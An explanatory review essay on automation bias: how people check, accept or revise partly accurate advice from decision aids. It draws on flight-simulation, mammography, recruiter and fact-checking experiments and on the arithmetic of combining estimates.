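# How people check and revise advice from decision aids that are only partly right

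## Decision aids and the habit of accepting their advice

A decision aid is a system that advises a person on a judgement the person still makes. A navigation app, for example, suggests a route, but the driver can take a different one. In a breast clinic, software may mark suspicious regions on an X-ray or suggest a risk category, but the radiologist still decides what goes into the patient's record. A thermostat is not a decision aid, because it switches the heating on automatically.

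People can catch a decision aid's mistakes, which is one reason to leave the judgement with them. A driver can see the road signs, for example, and a radiologist can see the image. But since the 1990s, researchers in aviation, psychology and medicine have found that people often follow wrong advice even when they could easily check the evidence against it. They call this automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. Some definitions are looser, such as the "tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations" described in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies. The narrower definition is easier to test because it specifies what the person has stopped doing.

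Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is overlooking a problem that the aid failed to report, as when a driver misses the signs for a closed bridge because a navigation app gave no alert. A commission error is following the aid's advice when it is wrong, as when a driver follows the app past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

Complacency, a related term, means monitoring a system too little because one assumes it is working. It differs from automation bias, which concerns what people base their decisions on. The two often occur together, especially in omission errors. But automation bias can occur without complacency, as when someone checks every reading conscientiously and still gives the aid's output too much weight.

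### The standard experiment

Most experiments on commission errors follow roughly the same plan:

1. The experimenters give participants a task and an aid, often with a warning that the aid is good but not perfect.
2. On most trials the aid's advice is right, so participants learn that following it works.
3. On a few trials, the aid gives wrong advice. Valid contrary evidence is available at the same time, such as a gauge reading or the medical image itself.
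4. The experimenters count how often participants follow the wrong advice.

An experiment on the habit of accepting advice must give people evidence that contradicts the aid's wrong advice. Without it, following an aid that is usually right would be sensible, and the resulting errors would be bad luck. Many experimenters also estimate how many errors would have happened anyway, using either people who do the same task without the aid or the same people on trials where the advice is right.

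*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an influential early experiment with a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map, pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point, and a set of gauges, pressing a button whenever a reading entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated monitor, which announced these events and told them what to press.

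Over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each, the students faced 100 events. The monitor failed on twelve of them, spread across the session. On six it gave no message about a real event, and on the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the monitor could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students had no reason to believe the monitor over the instruments.

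Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student followed none of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students guessed that about 82% of the monitor's directives were right, when in fact 94% were, so blind faith in the monitor does not explain why they followed its wrong directives. Students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more of these commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, and people who had followed the monitor all along might well describe it as having been in charge.

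The habit also helped overall. Across all 100 events, students with the monitor responded correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Someone who obeyed every message and did nothing else would have scored 88. Following the monitor was therefore a decent policy for a busy person, except in the 12 events where following it led to the wrong response and checking the instruments would have led to the right one.

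Professional pilots have made the same kind of error as undergraduates. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

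Telling people to check an aid's advice does little to stop them from following it when it is wrong. In a second experiment with the flight task, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in two-person crews. Having a second crew member made no difference to commission errors. Neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each directive or telling students during training that they must verify. Training that explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, did help. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

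### Two routes to a commission error

A person can make a commission error either by never looking for evidence against the aid's output or by finding such evidence and discounting it, for instance by assuming that the computer is more reliable than the gauge. Making the evidence easier to find will help prevent errors by people who were not looking for it, but will do little for people who saw it and still trusted the computer.

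Counting button presses cannot separate the two, so Skitka tried another approach. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges (how often each is right) and the distance to the nearest airport. People who discount gauge evidence because a computer contradicts it should favour the computer here too.

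Students did not favor the computer over the gauges. Their average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and they mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight task came from failing to check the gauges, not from discounting them.

The conclusion is plausible, but the scenario was an easy test. The students saw both readings, with percentages attached, and had no other task. Discounting might still appear under a heavy workload, or after an hour in which the computer has been right nearly every time. The average also hid differences between students, some of whom consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. Later process-control experiments, which logged users' checks, found evidence of both routes, and also that some people looked at a contrary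 reading without taking it in.

### Radiologists and simulated AI advice

Checking advice is harder for a radiologist, whose evidence is an image that takes skill to read rather than a gauge that is always accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The radiologists assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast findings that helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. They saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

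| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which adds that the very experienced readers had more than 15 years of practice on average. Even these readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

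These figures compare mammograms shown with correct suggestions to mammograms shown with wrong ones, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also notes that the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez accepts the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how much accuracy a real clinic would lose.

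The experiment measured well how much wrong advice lowered the radiologists' scores, but it cannot show how much of that drop came from a failure to check. A radiologist who studied the image, remained unsure and sided with the software would get the same score as one who accepted its advice after barely looking. An inexperienced radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row also has some reason to defer to the eleventh.

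### What later work has added

In a more recent study, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases unaided, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images, which is consistent with readers searching less when no prompt appeared. These are omission errors, this time measured against an unaided baseline.

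Wrong prompts had no such effect. On healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. Some of that rise may be due to the fixed order, since everyone read unaided first. The tool also gave each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100. On one healthy mammogram it marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there unaided, and only two did so with the tool. Perhaps the low scores reassured them, which would mean they considered how suspicious the tool rated each region instead of treating every mark as an alarm.

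The evidence on whether experience protects people from wrong advice is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the brain scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable when they read without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Junior residents' accuracy in choosing what to do next fell from 77.3% when the estimate was right to 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The juniors' median confidence in the wrong estimates was only 3 out of 5, so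 they were not simply credulous. These groups are small, and the residents read descriptions of findings instead of images, which makes evidence against the AI's estimate easier to use. Experience probably helps, but the results for very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment are a reason not to rely on it.

General training in AI does not guarantee that people will reject wrong advice either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI-literacy training, could consult a language model on six written cases. Physicians who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Since every participant had the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice,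 attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

The same output from a decision aid can change someone's answer either by prompting a fresh look at the evidence or through passive acceptance, which means adopting the output without checking it or weighing other evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some changed the category because the AI drew their attention to a finding they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

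In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers counted each piece of advice as right or wrong, and the user's main choice was whether to accept it. This applies even to the residents' risk percentages, because the wrong ones were off by at least 33 points and the researchers scored the answers by category. Outside the laboratory, the output of many aids can be partly right. An aid may value a house 5% too high, or draft a letter with one false sentence, and the user can keep most of that output and change the rest. Having to work out which part to change might lead users to look for evidence against the output, or they might think it is close enough to use as it stands. It is unclear whether the pattern of passive acceptance depends on advice that can only be right or wrong.

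## Right-or-wrong advice compared with partly accurate advice

Researchers call many decision aids "imperfect", but they use the word in two senses. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, an imperfect aid is usually one that is sometimes wrong. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) discusses, under the heading "Imperfect Automation", alarms that sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a traffic alert that was right about 75% of the time. In both papers, "imperfect" describes the aid's reliability across many cases.

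Other researchers call advice partly accurate when each output is somewhat off. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test and offered them a statistical model's forecasts. They told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Hardly any of its forecasts would be exactly correct, so the useful measure is how far each one is from the truth, not how many are right.

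Users need to correct an aid that is sometimes badly wrong differently from one that is always slightly off. If an app values 90 houses out of 100 correctly and gets ten badly wrong, the user needs to find those ten and leave the rest alone. If an app is 5% off on every house, the user could improve every valuation a little, but there are no large errors to find. Real aids often have both faults. For example, a valuation app may usually be within 5% but occasionally be off by half because it has the wrong floor area.

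### Forms of partly accurate output

What counts as an error, and what the user can do about it, depends on the form of the output.

| Output | What an error is | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimate, such as a house price | The distance between the estimate and the true value | The number, by any amount |
| Probability or score, such as a 40% risk of cancer | A gap between the stated probability and how often the event happens in such cases | The probability, or how much it counts in the decision |
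| Plan, such as a delivery route | A step that fails, a missing step or a bad order | Single steps or their order |
| Ranked list, such as possible diagnoses | The right answer is too low on the list or missing from it | Which item to choose, the order, or the list itself |
| Text with many claims, such as a draft report | A false claim or an important omission | Single claims, while keeping the rest |

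Errors in a probability are the hardest to see. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. A user learns little from any one outcome and would have to check many such days to see whether it rains on about 70% of them.

The steps of a plan often depend on each other, so correcting one can make another wrong. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* concerns aids that advise controllers on how to keep aircraft apart. A controller who turns one aircraft differently from how the aid advised may also have to reconsider its advice for nearby aircraft.

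A user given a list of alternatives still has to recognise the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI's two candidate answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. On the 46 questions that the AI got right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% without help to 60.9% with the two answers. On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The list did little to help people when the AI was wrong, but there was no sign that it made people less accurate, unlike the wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment.

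Written advice can be right in some parts even when its conclusion is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged the accuracy of sentences with help from a fact-checking assistant. When they saw only the assistant's search results and the evidence it had gathered, they scored 79.3% on sentences where its verdict was right, compared with 61.5% without help. On sentences where its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than without help, possibly because the evidence was still useful. The researchers could not confirm this because they grouped the cases by whether the final verdict was right and did not score the evidence separately.

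### A yes/no question

Suppose a user answers yes/no questions and is right 70% of the time. An aid is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's, meaning that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Over 100 questions, on average:

- Both are right on 56 (0.7 × 0.8).
- Only the aid is right on 24 (0.3 × 0.8).
- Only the user is right on 14 (0.7 × 0.2).
- Both are wrong on 6 (0.3 × 0.2), and since there are only two possible answers, they agree.

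The user and the aid disagree on 38 questions, and the aid is right on 24 of them, or about 63%. A user who knows nothing more about a particular question should therefore always side with the aid, which gives 80 right answers. Siding with the aid in 80% of disagreements would give 78, and tossing a coin would give 75. A user who always sides with the aid gives the aid's answer whether or not the two agree, so the user's own view never improves the final answer.

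The aid is wrong in 37% of the cases where the user disagrees with it, but in only about 10% of the cases where the user agrees (6 out of 62). Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check any fresh evidence available, such as the accurate gauges in Skitka's flight task, as long as checking doesn't take too much time or effort. Without such a check, passive acceptance of the aid's advice is the best policy here, although an experimenter who counts only commission errors would record it as a failing.

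Users often do worse than they would by always accepting the aid's answer. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked students whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. An aid answered first, and the students knew that it was right 93% of the time. In three experiments, the students' hit and false-alarm rates correspond to about 84% correct without the aid and 90% with it, compared with about 93% if they had always accepted its answer. They scored roughly as well as they would have by siding with the aid in 93% of disagreements, although the pattern of their answers did not fit that strategy.

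Some people seem to accept an aid's advice passively. In *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance* (Mahoney and Houpt, 2019), students judged whether bars on a screen were short or long. In some conditions they chose the answer themselves after seeing the aid's, and in others they pressed a button to agree or disagree with it. When the aid was 95% accurate and the choice was to agree or disagree, some students agreed very quickly whatever the aid recommended, which was also a good way to score points. Students did slightly better with this aid when agreeing or disagreeing (93.0% against 91.4% on the easier bars), but with an 80% accurate aid they did better when choosing directly (85.3% against 82.7%).

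Users who know which of their own answers to trust can do better than by always accepting the aid's advice. Suppose half the questions are familiar to the user, who gets 90% of those right and 50% of the others, for an average of 70%. If the aid is right 80% of the time in both halves, the user can answer the familiar questions alone and follow the aid on the rest. Together they get 85% right, which is more than either would alone.

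The example works only because the user knows how good the aid is on the familiar questions. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that such knowledge matters even when the person and the algorithm both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes/no answer does worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The only exception is that the rule can switch to the other party when that party is completely certain.

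Being 90% sure of an answer is not enough to justify overruling the aid. Over 100 such answers, the user will be wrong on about ten. If the aid disagrees on exactly those ten, the user will be wrong every time they overrule it. To rule this out, either the user's and the aid's errors must be independent, or the user needs a record of who tends to be right when they disagree.

An aid can also show its confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a rule that accepted the AI's answer or kept the person's according to the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities. On one task this gave the highest accuracy of any arrangement, though the researchers calculated it from answers people had already given. They also warn that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. People may also ignore the information. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's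 experiments, the aid showed a number for the strength of its evidence. The students did no better with the number than without it, although by the theory the researchers used, an ideal user could have combined it with their own impression to get roughly 96% right.

### A numerical estimate

A user who disagrees with an aid's numerical estimate can settle on a value between the aid's and their own, which isn't possible with a yes/no answer. Suppose the user and the aid each estimate a quantity, and the standard deviation (typical size) of their errors is 15 for the user and 10 for the aid. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that both are unbiased, meaning neither is too high or too low on average.

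Let *w* be the weight on the aid, from 0 (keep one's own estimate) to 1 (accept the aid's). The final estimate is *w* times the aid's number plus (1 − *w*) times the user's. The variance of its error, which is the standard deviation squared, is:

100*w*² + 225(1 − *w*)²

The variance is smallest where its slope is zero, so 200*w* = 450(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 225/325, or about 0.69. At that value, the variance is about 69 and the standard deviation is about 8.3. This is lower than the aid's 10, even though the user is much less accurate than the aid.

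The weight does not have to be exact. Full acceptance has a variance of 100, and setting the formula equal to 100 gives *w* = 1 and *w* = 5/13, or about 0.38. Any weight between them gives a lower variance than full acceptance. A user who averages the two estimates equally gets a standard deviation of 9.0 without needing to know who is more accurate. With independent, unbiased errors, averaging is more accurate than accepting the aid's number as long as the user's standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times the aid's.

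*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces the method of combining estimates to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. The method works because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If the true value is 100, the user says 88 and the aid says 106, giving the aid's estimate a weight of 0.69 produces a combined estimate of about 100.4. When both estimates are too high, their errors don't cancel. If the user says 120 and the aid says 106, the combined estimate is about 110, and the user would have done better to accept the aid's. Combining therefore improves accuracy on average over many estimates, but not in every case.

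An average weight of 0.69 does not by itself reduce the error. Suppose a user reaches that average by accepting the aid's number outright in 69% of cases and ignoring it in the rest, without knowing when the aid is more accurate. The standard deviation of the error is then about 11.8, which is worse than always accepting. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that when weights vary independently of the estimates, the error variance rises by the variance of the weights multiplied by the variance of the difference between the estimates. Experimenters who measure how far people move towards advice therefore need to look at individual answers as well as the average.

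Revising an estimate toward the aid's does not by itself show that a user checked the advice. A user who moves 69% of the way to the aid's number on every question is not accepting it passively, since they still give weight to their own estimate, but they may not have looked for any evidence against the aid's number. When advice is partly accurate, people can benefit from having their own estimate without having any reason to investigate the aid's.

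### When the errors go together

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a user and an aid often work from the same information, such as the same floor plan or X-ray. A user who sees the aid's number first may also form an estimate close to it and take on some of its error. According to *Forecast combinations*, statistical forecasts based on overlapping information rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, so combining them may gain little.

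*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives the formulas for this case, and the table applies them to the user and aid above. A correlation of 0 means that the two errors have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the aid | Standard deviation at that weight | Weights that beat full acceptance |
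|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 8.3 | 0.38 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 9.3 | 0.53 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 9.8 | 0.71 to 1 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 10 | None below 1 |

If the aid's and the user's errors have a correlation of 0.5, a user who still gives the aid's number a weight of 0.69 does slightly worse than one who accepts it. When the correlation reaches 0.67, the ratio of the aid's standard deviation to the user's, the user's own estimate should get no weight. By this arithmetic, revising the aid's number is better than accepting it only if the user adds information that the aid doesn't already have.

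When the correlation between the user's errors and the aid's is above 0.67, the best weight on the aid is more than 1. If the user says 130 and the aid 115, the best answer is then below 115, because both are probably too high, the user's by more. This is of little practical use. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) note in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* that when errors are highly correlated, estimates of the best weight are very uncertain, and that keeping weights between 0 and 1 usually adds little error by comparison.

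Correlated errors can also mislead users about how good the combined answer is. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* (Magnus and Vasnev, 2023) shows that ignoring the correlation can make the range of likely error look much too narrow. A user whose estimate is close to the aid's may take the agreement as confirmation when both have made the same mistake.

Bias is a separate problem. If the user and the aid both overestimate by 10 on average, combining their estimates with any weight between 0 and 1 still leaves an average overestimate of 10. Outside evidence, such as the actual sale prices of similar houses, can correct this bias.

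### How a cut-off turns estimates into right or wrong answers

The way an aid is scored can turn its estimates into right-or-wrong advice. For example, doctors might order a biopsy when a patient's risk of cancer is above 25%, and experimenters might score the aid as right or wrong by whether its estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold.

| Estimated risk | True risk | Error | Score with a 25% cut-off |
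|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10 points | Right |
| 28% | 23% | 5 points | Wrong |

The estimate with twice the error counts as right. Right-or-wrong scoring can also misrepresent how much users correct the advice. A doctor who lowers the 40% to 32% removes most of the error but gets no credit, while one who lowers the 28% to 24% makes a smaller correction but gets credit for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

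Experiments on alarms use cut-offs of this kind. Dixon and colleagues' participants watched a gauge with a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, so a reading of 6,290 was safe but 6,310 counted as a system failure. In Wickens and Colcombe's task, an aircraft counted as a conflict if it would pass three miles away, but not if it would pass four miles away. They also tried an alert with a middle level for these close cases, but it brought no overall benefit. In one experiment, it slowed the pilots' responses when their other task, keeping a cursor on target, was difficult.

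A cut-off between right and wrong is reasonable when the decision is yes or no, such as whether a pilot should turn or a patient should have a biopsy. But the cut-off discards the information needed to tell whether people revise partly accurate advice well. Dietvorst and colleagues kept more of this information by paying participants according to their average error. In their first experiment, the bonus was $5 for an average error within five percentiles and fell by $1 for each additional five percentiles.

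Right-or-wrong scoring remains common in research on AI advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes experiments that count how often people accept right advice and override wrong advice, and it recommends measuring both whether people using AI catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A yes/no aid tests these on different questions, but a draft can test both in the same answer. An editor might remove a false sentence and also "correct" a true one, and a single mark for the finished draft would hide both changes.

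## When users decide to check the advice

Checking an aid's advice takes time and effort, so even a careful user won't check everything. One way to explain the decision is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it should prevent. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of cases and an unnoticed error costs £200. Accepting the advice unchecked then costs £10 per case on average, so a check that always finds the error is worth making if it costs less than that. A check that finds only half of the errors is worth making only if it costs less than £5.

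On this account, accepting advice without checking it is sometimes sensible, and users will check less as an aid becomes more reliable. The account also gives users a reason to check a partly accurate aid if, for example, nine drafts out of ten contain a mistake. But if most of the mistakes are trivial, the expected loss may still be too small to justify a search.

### A model of checking

Dell'Acqua turned this account into a mathematical model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. An AI with precision *a* gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The density of the scores (how thickly they cluster around each value) is *as*ᵃ⁻¹ for good candidates and *a*(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹ for bad ones. When *a* is 1, both densities are flat and the score carries no information. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and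 bad candidates' scores near 0.

If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a candidate with score *s* is good:

odds = (*s* / (1 − *s*))ᵃ⁻¹

At *a* = 2, for example, a score of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

The recruiter can follow the score or run a check that reveals the truth but subtracts *C* from the payoff. The payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Following an 80% score means hiring the candidate and being wrong 20% of the time. In general, the risk of error is the probability that the candidate is good or the probability that they are bad, whichever is smaller. Checking is worthwhile only when that risk is greater than *C*, so the recruiter checks only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* = 0.2, that means between 20% and 80%.

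| Precision *a* | Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases checked | Error rate in unchecked cases | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Errors remain only in the unchecked cases, so the final error rate is the share of unchecked cases multiplied by the error rate among them. When *a* rises from 1.5 to 2, the unchecked share quadruples, from 10% to 40%, while the error rate among those cases falls by less than a third, so the final error rate rises. When *a* rises from 2 to 4, the unchecked share only about doubles, while the error rate among those cases falls by three quarters, so the final error rate falls. It peaks at about 4.4%, when *a* is roughly 2.35.

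The recruiter acts sensibly throughout. The average loss per case, counting both errors and the effort of checking, falls steadily from 0.19 at *a* = 1.5 to 0.16 at *a* = 2 and 0.05 at *a* = 4. With a better AI, the effort the recruiter saves outweighs the loss from extra errors. An employer who bears the losses from errors but not the effort of checking may see only that the decisions have got worse.

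The model's results depend heavily on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that a check always finds the truth. If checks are instead right 90% of the time, the recruiter checks only when the probability is between 30% and 70%. The final error rate is 10% with a useless AI, 13% at *a* = 2 and 4% at *a* = 4, so it still rises before it falls as the AI improves. But if checks are right only 70% of the time, checking is never worth the effort, even when the AI provides no information. The recruiter might as well follow the AI every time, and a better AI then always means fewer errors. The surprising result that a better AI can lead to more errors therefore applies only where people can find the truth fairly reliably when they check.

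The recruiter in the model also knows exactly how good the AI is, whereas real users have to learn this. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a model in which users choose between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it. They learn how good the AI really is only when they verify. Otherwise, their impression of it is noisier and too favourable. If that is realistic, people who stop checking also stop collecting the evidence that might persuade them to start again.

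### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the account in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so each decision had a right answer. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

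Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. They judged the first four résumés alone and practised with the AI on the next eight, with feedback after every decision. The results come from the remaining 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

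| AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| Lower-performing (75%) | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| High-performing (85%) | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

(The figures for recruiters with an AI are estimates that adjust for differences between the groups.)

The recruiters with the lower-performing AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the high-performing one, a large and statistically clear difference. They also opened slightly more sections of each résumé, but that difference and the one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The main evidence that the lower-performing AI led to better decisions comes from a second measure, a ten-point scale that gave recruiters more credit for right answers they were confident in. The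 lower-performing AI raised scores by 0.29 from an unaided average of 7.08, and the high-performing AI raised them by 0.08. This difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

The time figures only partly fit the model. Recruiters without an AI spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with the high-performing or perfect AI, though under the model they should have checked the most, since they had nothing else to go on. Recruiters with the lower-performing AI took longer, perhaps because they did their normal review and also compared the AI's recommendations with their own views.

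It is also unclear whether the high-performing AI made recruiters less attentive. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, and would have scored about 85% instead of 74% if they had followed all of them. They lost accuracy by overruling good advice, perhaps after checking too little to know when the AI was wrong. This conflicts with a summary by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who wrote that they "blindly followed" the AI. Collins quotes the summary in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, which was then an unpublished working paper. Recruiters with the lower-performing AI agreed with it only 53% of the time, compared with the roughly 61% expected if they had ignored it completely and their errors were independent of its errors. Some of them may have been inclined to reject its advice rather than check it.

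The experiment varied the quality of the AI, but every AI advised on the same yes/no decision. It therefore tests whether the effort of checking explains when people check, but not whether they check more when the output takes a different form, such as an estimate they can adjust or a draft they can edit.

### Fact-checkers who could see the AI's estimate

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) compared how much people checked the same aid's advice on different cases. They asked online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with an AI estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated. Participants could search the web before giving their own probability, and they earned more for accurate answers.

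In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. This is expected if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, since a check is most useful when the AI is least certain.

In the second stage, participants saw the AI's estimates for only some statements. They spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each statement with an estimate, compared with 48.3 seconds without one. They reported using outside sources for 63% of statements with estimates and 69% without, and clicked a search link for 37% and 42% respectively. These are relative reductions of roughly 8% to 11%. By comparison, recruiters with Dell'Acqua's high-performing AI spent nearly 40% less time than those with the lower-performing one.

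The drop in effort did little harm. Participants were right on 72.3% of statements with the AI's estimates and 68.9% without them. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often participants would have been right using only their own information. Seeing the AI's estimates lowered this rate by only 0.1 percentage points overall, which could be chance, but by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. Unlike Dell'Acqua, they found no sign that people would have done better with less precise advice.

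One likely reason is that the participants' checks were not very accurate. When the AI's estimate was 50%, and so gave no help, participants were right only 62% of the time. In the model, people lose little by skipping checks this weak.

Overconfidence was a bigger problem than reduced effort. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. They would have done better to follow the AI whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how little weight they gave the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The cost-of-checking account explains when people look for evidence, but it doesn't cover this overconfidence. Someone who looks briefly and then feels certain may reject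 correct advice.

The most accurate arrangement the researchers tested accepted the AI's answer automatically when the AI was confident and left the other cases to people. It was right 74.9% of the time. Showing people the AI's estimates for the cases left to them made almost no difference. The researchers also estimated the effect of using a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4% of statements. People would still judge about 14% of statements better than the AI, but leaving those to them would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people instead made every decision while seeing the AI's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

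### When rejecting advice takes more work

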